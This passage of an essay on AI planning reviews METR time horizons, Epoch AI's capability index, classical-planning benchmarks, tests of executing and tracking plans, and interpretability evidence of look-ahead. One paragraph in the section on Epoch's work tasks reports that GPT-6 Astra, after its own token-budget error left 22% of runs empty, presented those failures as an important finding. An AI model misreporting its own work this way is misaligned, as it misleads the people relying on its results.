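None of the animal studies measured planning horizon and general intelligence in the same individuals, but researchers have measures for AI models that seem similar to both. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, combines models' scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index of general capability. If the two measures rise together, that seems to support the third reading of Dung's claim, that AI models that do well across many benchmarks also plan further ahead. How much it supports the claim depends on why the measures rise together and whether long tasks need long plans.

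### From human working time to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the task time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data into another format, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

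METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. The AI agent makes about eight attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, the agent's chance of success is

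$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

Here β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is one half.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The curve depends only on ratios of lengths, so it crosses 50% at one hour, which is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours. These figures give a β of 1. An eight-hour task is eight times as long as the 50% horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 8), or 11%. The agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, whereas under Ord's half-life model it would be about a third.

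An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's even odds of success at two hours are an average across tasks, and its odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether a model can do a task therefore depends on much besides the task's length.

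The human times also depend on who does the tasks. METR's experts start each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make repairs to METR's own software than the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A model's horizon would be much shorter if it were measured against people who know the project.

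### Longer horizons and wider error bars

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Over this period, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. On the expanded suite, horizons have doubled every 131 days (107 to 161) since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. Some of this apparent acceleration came from changing the test, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

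The table gives METR's January estimates for five models. The last row is a later estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) reported it in March, after joining METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
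| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than a working day to more than a working week. Cotra explains that the model could do nearly all the tasks in the suite, so the suite couldn't measure how much more it could do. The human times were also least reliable for the long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

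The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate of any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

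On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

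The update also included tasks that a program can't easily score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. In another, they rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models rated arguments less well than people did. A week-long horizon on checkable software tasks therefore doesn't imply a week-long horizon on research, where much of the planning is deciding what is worth doing.

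### A general factor among AI models

Like g in people, the general capability factor in AI models accounts for positive correlations among scores on different tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, about four times the average that Poirier found between cognitive tasks in animals. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

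Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same pattern with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variance, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. The first component captured about half the variance, much as g does in human intelligence tests, and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Earlier analyses of smaller sets of benchmarks had also found one dominant dimension. However, Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the nearest matches in the data, which may make the pattern look clearer than it is.

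An index has to overcome the problem that few models have taken all the same benchmarks, and that old benchmarks stop being informative once every new model scores close to 100%. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating a capability C for each model, along with a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The predicted score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}} .$$

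Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be placed on one scale, provided that other models' results link their benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach, with its scale set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 27% and GPT-5 would score 73%.

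The order of the models on this scale is safer to use than the distances between them, because the size of a gap has no fixed meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100.

Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models score higher on it if they do well on benchmarks of simulated office work, operating a computer or building factories in a video game, and lower if they do well at understanding video or very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest all came from OpenAI. Two models with the same general score could therefore differ in how well they act over many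 steps.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Dung's correlation might follow from the nature of intelligence in the deep world, but in the contingent world it could disappear as soon as a developer stopped paying to improve performance on long tasks. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

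METR's results complicate that interpretation. In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4's at 101, although GPT-5 was among the least Claude-like models on Epoch AI's second component and Opus 4 was among the most. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, and GPT-5 was the newer model. But if strength as an agent were a separate ability that determined the length of tasks a model can complete, one would expect Opus 4 to have the longer time horizon.

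### How closely the index follows time horizons

Ho and colleagues' combined capability scores also predicted METR's time horizons better than single benchmarks typically did. The median benchmark explained 62% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79. Some individual benchmarks did better, but they shared at most 13 models with METR's data, too few for a precise estimate. With 13 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.42 to 0.93.

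Even so, this correlation is much stronger than the correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between intelligence and planning measures in humans. One reason is that the sample spans a wide range of ability, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, much as a sample of primates from lemurs to great apes would. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task, and gives METR's time horizons as an example.

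Suppose that the index and the logarithm of the time horizon each correlate with release date at 0.9. The formula used earlier for patience in animals would then reduce a correlation of 0.79 between them to about −0.1 among models released at the same time, and a correlation of 0.9 to 0.47. These figures are not estimates, because the correlations with release date are invented, but they show how easily a shared upward trend could produce the whole relationship.

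Adjusting for release date can also remove too much. Newer models do better because developers trained them with more computing power and better methods. If these raised general capability, which then made longer tasks possible, release date would be a proxy for the cause Dung has in mind. Comparing models from the same few months avoids both problems, but the differences between such models are small and METR's error bars are wide. On the original suite, for example, GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes (68 to 281) and that of Claude Opus 4.1, from about the same time, was 114 minutes (56 to 215).

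The two measures also overlap in content. The benchmarks behind Epoch AI's index include repairs to real software, office work and computer use, which are similar to METR's tasks. A correlation between the measures therefore partly reflects their shared use of agentic tasks. The same problem arises when researchers correlate planning ability with scores on an intelligence battery that includes a planning test. Researchers could fix this by computing an index from short questions alone, such as those in GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science, and checking how well it predicts the time horizons.

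### Similar scores, different work

Epoch AI has compared its index with how well models do its own staff's work. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came joint first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Their scores on the index are also close, at 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

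A month later, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top of the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither model reached the employee standard on any task.

This is a useful counterexample because the two models are close in age, so release date can't explain the gap. But it is only one pair of models. With 11 tasks, as in the October round, a gap of 18 points would result if one model fully succeeded and the other completely failed on just two of them. The tasks required taste and judgement as well as planning. When Epoch AI asked for a graphic in its own style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, which isn't a failure to look ahead.

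One failure in the October round did involve planning. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a token budget (the amount of text each could produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. It hadn't allowed for the budget's effect on later results, and it didn't trace the missing answers back to that early choice.

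The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) shows larger gaps. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

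According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026. Their equal scores on freelance work are therefore what a general factor would predict. Fable 5.2's score is twice as high, but on an all-or-nothing test, a small difference in general capability could produce that gap without any special talent for long work. If a project has ten parts that must all be good enough, an agent that gets each part right 85.5% of the time completes 21% of projects, while one that gets each part right 91.5% of the time completes 41%.

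Freelance projects also fail for reasons unrelated to planning. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of the failures in the first round involved work below professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. Poor planning could leave a project incomplete, but an agent with an excellent plan and poor musical judgment would still produce a poor soundtrack.

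Some forecasters use the index to estimate time horizons that METR hasn't measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's.

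Part of this gap may come from whose time was used to measure the tasks. If the companies used the time experienced staff take, who can be 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders, the remaining gap with OpenAI's figure would be roughly two- to sevenfold. Messier tasks could account for some of the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, such as those with a changing environment or limited resources, even when the tasks took people equally long. But models improved at a similar rate on tidier and messier tasks, so the trend may carry over to ordinary work even if the task lengths themselves don't.

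### Agentic training and scaffolds

AI developers train their models on many of the abilities these tests measure. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and models have improved fastest in those fields. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in training environments for particular industries. If a company trains one model on both science questions and week-long programming projects, the model's general score and time horizon will both rise, even if neither ability helps the other.

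Researchers could separate these effects by training one copy of a model only on short questions from many fields and another copy only on long agentic tasks. If the first copy's time horizon grew, general capability would be lengthening the tasks it can complete. If the second copy's scores on short questions rose, training on long tasks would be improving its general capability. Comparing released models can't establish either effect, because their developers trained them on both kinds of task.

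A time horizon also depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, notes, memory and repeated turns. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. If the scaffold keeps a list of what remains to be done, the model has to remember less. The general score, however, may come from benchmarks run without a scaffold.

METR's January update ran five models on the same tasks in its old testing system, Vivaria, and a newer one, Inspect, which gives some idea of how much the surrounding software matters. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates in the two systems, which METR attributes to their sensitivity to the scaffold. On the new suite, the results of the three models METR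 tested differed very little between the two systems.

Effects of this size can't explain a rise from minutes to days, but they could reverse the order of two leading models. The comparison also understates what scaffolds can do, because both systems gave the models tools and repeated turns. Researchers would have to rerun the long tasks without the model's notes and memory to find out how much of its time horizon comes from its scaffold.

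Dung's claim is about systems, so it may be reasonable to attribute planning to the whole system. But then the general capability score should be measured on that same system, because otherwise a correlation across AI systems would relate the intelligence of one system to the planning of another.

### Long tasks without long plans

METR describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty. If so, it may correlate with general capability simply because more capable models solve harder problems. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results and then converts it into human working time, the reverse of METR's approach. To the extent that this conversion works, a time horizon is close to a general capability score expressed in hours, and its agreement with Epoch AI's index is mainly agreement between two measures of capability.

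The time a task takes humans isn't an even scale of its difficulty for AI models, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks get hardly any harder for AI models as they get longer. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is evidence against the idea that longer tasks are harder mainly because they require longer plans, since half-hour tasks should then be clearly harder than two-minute ones.

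METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

That example tests coherence more than planning horizon. The agent has to remember its earlier attempts, notice when a repair has failed and keep working towards the same goal. If its memory and judgement were good enough, it could finish the task by looking only one repair ahead.

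The reasons why agents fail point the same way. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, and sorted them by cause:

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
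| Other | 1 | 1 |

Poor planning and poor choice of tools account for only 10 of the 63 failures. The clearest change is that o1 rarely repeated an action that had already failed. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. Some cases of giving up too early could also be due to a poor plan that left the agent with nothing to try. Still, these records suggest that better error correction did more than planning further ahead to help models complete longer tasks.

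A test of foresight would include an early choice that is hard to undo. For example, an agent might have to decide how to store a company's records before learning which reports its managers will want, but with enough information at the start to work out which format will suit them. Researchers could then vary how far ahead the agent must plan by moving the first report from the second step to the fiftieth while keeping the total work the same. Simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench, where an agent stocks and runs a vending machine, are closer to such a test than debugging is, because today's orders limit what the agent can sell next week.

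## Controlled tests of planning in AI systems

Poor planning accounted for a minority of the failures that Kwa and colleagues examined on METR's long tasks. A long task requires an agent to form a plan, carry it out without slips, and keep track of its progress. A time horizon measures these abilities together, but researchers can test them separately, for example by asking a model for a plan without having it carry the plan out, or by giving it a finished plan and counting how many steps it completes. They can also look inside a network for signs that it is preparing for a later step.

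### Forming a plan

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Nothing happens by chance, so a program can check any plan step by step.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give an example with four blocks. A red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The agent can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan has four steps:

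1. take the yellow block off the orange one
2. put the yellow block on the table
3. pick up the orange block
4. put it on the red block.

The goal doesn't involve the yellow block, so moving it is useful only as a step toward the goal. OpenAI's GPT-4 found a valid six-step plan, but two of the steps moved the red block to the table unnecessarily.

PlanBench has 600 problems of this kind, with three to five blocks each, and GPT-4 solved 34% of them. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan. The researchers also disguised the problems by renaming the actions and facts, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The new names make no difference to a conventional planning program, but GPT-4, given no example, went from 210 correct plans to one.

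Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, concluded that language models cannot plan by themselves. They argued that a model instead retrieves something similar to plans in its training data. They also argued that a system which takes the same time to produce every token (a word or part of a word) cannot be reasoning in a principled way, since some problems need far more work than others. They thought other researchers had been too generous in judging models on things like wedding plans, which can look sensible until someone tries to carry them out and finds that two steps conflict.

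In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the model solved 98% of the ordinary block problems and 53% of the disguised ones. On 110 larger problems that required at least 20 steps, it solved 24%. It recognised 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible, and for most of the others it wrote a full plan that could not work. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

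The negative verdict no longer holds for the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, such as stacking blocks, delivering goods and pushing boxes around a grid. The largest had 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. They compared language models with planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition. The planning programs had up to 30 minutes per problem. The researchers then replaced every name in the problems with a random string. The table gives the number of problems each system solved.

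| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Results differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Gemini also used far more computing power than the planning programs, which ran on a single processor core.

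Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, but only in four of the eight domains. The random names lowered its score by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains where it recognised the puzzle and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it were mainly recalling known solutions, its score should have fallen more where it did not recognise the puzzle. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that language models only retrieve plans.

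Unfamiliar names lower some models' success rates more than others'. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the facts in block-stacking problems a few at a time, without changing any of the shortest plans. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% when every fact had a new name, although none of the problems needed more than 12 steps. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems when the names were random, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. The models that solved more of the problems with ordinary names also depended less on familiar words.

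These results fit Dung's prediction, since planning improved greatly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 as the models became more generally capable. They have the same weakness as the time horizon data, because newer models are better at almost everything.

### Long plans that need little foresight

A plan with hundreds of steps may require little looking ahead. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on block problems in which it had to find target blocks, each in a different tower, and stack them in a given order. The classical planner LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25 targets, while Gemini 3 Pro solved some problems with over 100. Gemini 3 Pro could also solve the same problems rewritten as abstract graphs with no mention of blocks, though it then began to fail at about 90 targets and failed consistently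 after 150.

The shortest plan for these problems follows a simple recipe. The agent clears whatever is on top of each target and then stacks the targets from the bottom up. Moving a block takes two actions, so if dᵢ blocks cover target *i* and there are *m* targets, the shortest plan has

$$2(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_m) + 2(m - 1)$$

steps. With 100 targets under three blocks each, that makes 798 steps. But the agent can deal with each tower separately, and clearing one tower never makes another harder. The plan is long but the agent's planning horizon can be short.

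Bohnet and colleagues also put two targets in each tower, which meant the towers could no longer be treated so simply. The model still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%. Even 21% is rather low for plans that the paper describes as tracking the optimum with near-perfect precision.

Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of its length. At this rate, a 1,000-step plan would take about 47,000 tokens. This scaling counters the argument about constant time per token, because a model can spend more time on a harder problem by writing more tokens. It may also explain why the model tended to fail suddenly as problems grew, since its failures often came near the upper end of the token counts.

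Planning may also consist of more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 11 small open models 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions asked whether an action was possible now or what it would change. Others asked whether an agent could ever reach a certain state, or which facts must become true on the way to a goal. A statistical model with two abilities fitted the answers better than a model with one. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

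$$P = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2),$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the model answers correctly 27% of the time, and perfecting the stronger ability would raise this only to 30%.

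Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to judge single actions, but had little effect on the ability to judge what is reachable. That second ability seems closer to long-range planning, and o1-preview's trouble with impossible problems may have reflected the same weakness. If the pattern held for all models, general capability would correlate with only one part of planning. However, the largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, and the two-ability statistical model predicted held-out answers only slightly better than the one-ability version (86.1% against 84.7%). The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the strongest models, at least, can now solve whole planning problems.

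### Carrying out a plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list that paired common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, naming them in that order should give totals of 12 and then 7. The named words serve as the plan, and the list provides all the knowledge the model needs.

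Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without reasoning before each answer, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested over many turns, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models kept going for longer, even though the task did not require them to devise a plan or recall facts. A more capable model can therefore complete longer tasks without being able to make longer plans.

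The models also became less accurate as the task went on, whereas people usually improve with practice. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they also did worse when it contained errors. A model that has learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text may follow a series of wrong answers with another wrong answer.

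When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier mistakes no longer made later ones more likely, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the pattern of earlier answers. They may also have been less affected because they worked out each turn afresh, and their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history helped models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

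In another experiment, the models received many words at once and had to give only the final total. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six words. The table shows how many words reasoning models could add with at least 80% accuracy, and the per-step error rate this would imply if every step were equally likely to fail.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
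|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 steps |

Performance on this test is a poor guide to performance on classical planning problems. GPT-5 carried out 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues it solved only 27% more of the ordinary problems and fewer of the block-stacking ones (21 against 28). In AI models, the ability to carry out steps reliably can therefore be separate from the ability to choose them, as it was in the patients of Shallice and Burgess.

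Adding numbers is much simpler than most real work, which offers many possible actions at each step and often lets an agent undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real tasks. More recent models still struggle with long chains on harder problems. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D worlds in which one mechanical event has to set off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short chains. The decline was smallest when it worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold for programming. This benchmark doesn't supply the plan, so the decline could come from bad design rather than faulty execution.

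### Keeping track of a plan

An agent can also have a good plan and carry out each step competently but lose track of the state of its work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) gives agents long data analysis tasks in which later questions build on earlier ones, and sorts their mistakes by cause. Errors specific to long tasks made up between 52% (for GPT-5.4) and 69% (for Kimi K2.6) of all errors. Most often, the agent built on an earlier result that was wrong. Agents also worked from the wrong version of an analysis, for instance by failing to restore an earlier one, and less often failed to recall or use information from earlier in the task.

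So a bigger memory alone may not help much, because the agent also has to identify which stored information is still true. Writing things down seems to help with simple records. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models did not lose count when they kept a written counter, but in a separate experiment with 196 dependent steps, a count that the model kept only implicitly became inaccurate. Models in the same study had more trouble recognising what they had seen before, and late in a run they increasingly reported new codes as ones they had already seen.

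A scaffold can keep such a counter, or a list of finished steps, for the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem how to tell whether success comes from the model or the software around it. Researchers could test memory for plans more directly by giving a model a plan, interrupting it with unrelated work, and checking whether it resumes at the right step without a reminder.

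### Look-ahead inside neural networks

Researchers look inside the network to find out whether a model represented a later step when it took an earlier one, because tests of behaviour can't show this. They often start with a probe, a small program trained to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers change the activity and see whether the output changes.

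Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes one of their tests, in which the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Internal features that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line, not only when it reached the end and needed a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model's output changed, so the feature was helping to cause what the model wrote later.

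Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe can be misleading when used alone. In three families of open models, a probe at the end of the first line could detect the coming rhyme, more easily in larger models. But when the researchers replaced the internal activity at that point, it substantially affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models relied throughout on the word they had to rhyme with. Using only the probe, the researchers would have concluded that planning increases with size in all three families.

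*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides better evidence that planning ability increases with model size, from tests of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" first. But the models were preparing for a word that came almost immediately, and with rhyming couplets even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

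Chess allows tests of planning further ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the search that the full program adds. They chose puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves. When they altered the network's activity one square at a time, changes at squares where pieces would land in later moves had unusually large effects on its choice of next move. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, but only the alterations show that the network uses this information.

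Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines of play. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), preferences the network learned in training can override look-ahead when it chooses a move.

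Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Using probes, they found plans in the agent's internal activity, and altering those plans changed what it did. The plans appeared at the same stage of training that the agent began to do better when given extra time to compute. The agent's method resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time.

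This agent had no built-in model of the puzzle or search procedure, and its training was model-free, like that of the Q-learner in the first section. Model-free training can therefore produce something like model-based control. Animal studies should take this into account, because an animal that has learned only from reward may still have learned to look ahead.

These planning horizons all cover a line of verse, a few chess moves or a single puzzle, which is much shorter than a plan for next week. Language models seem to make longer plans in writing, just as they needed written reasoning to add more than a few numbers. How far a language model can plan may therefore depend more on how much it can write and keep consistent than on what it can work out in one pass through the network.

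### Planners without general intelligence

The Go program AlphaGo searches many moves ahead, guided by learned judgements about positions. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a separately trained network for each game. Neither program can plan anything outside its games, such as a shopping trip. Both plan well within them despite having almost no general intelligence, which is the reverse of the dissociation in brain-injured patients with a high IQ and disordered lives.

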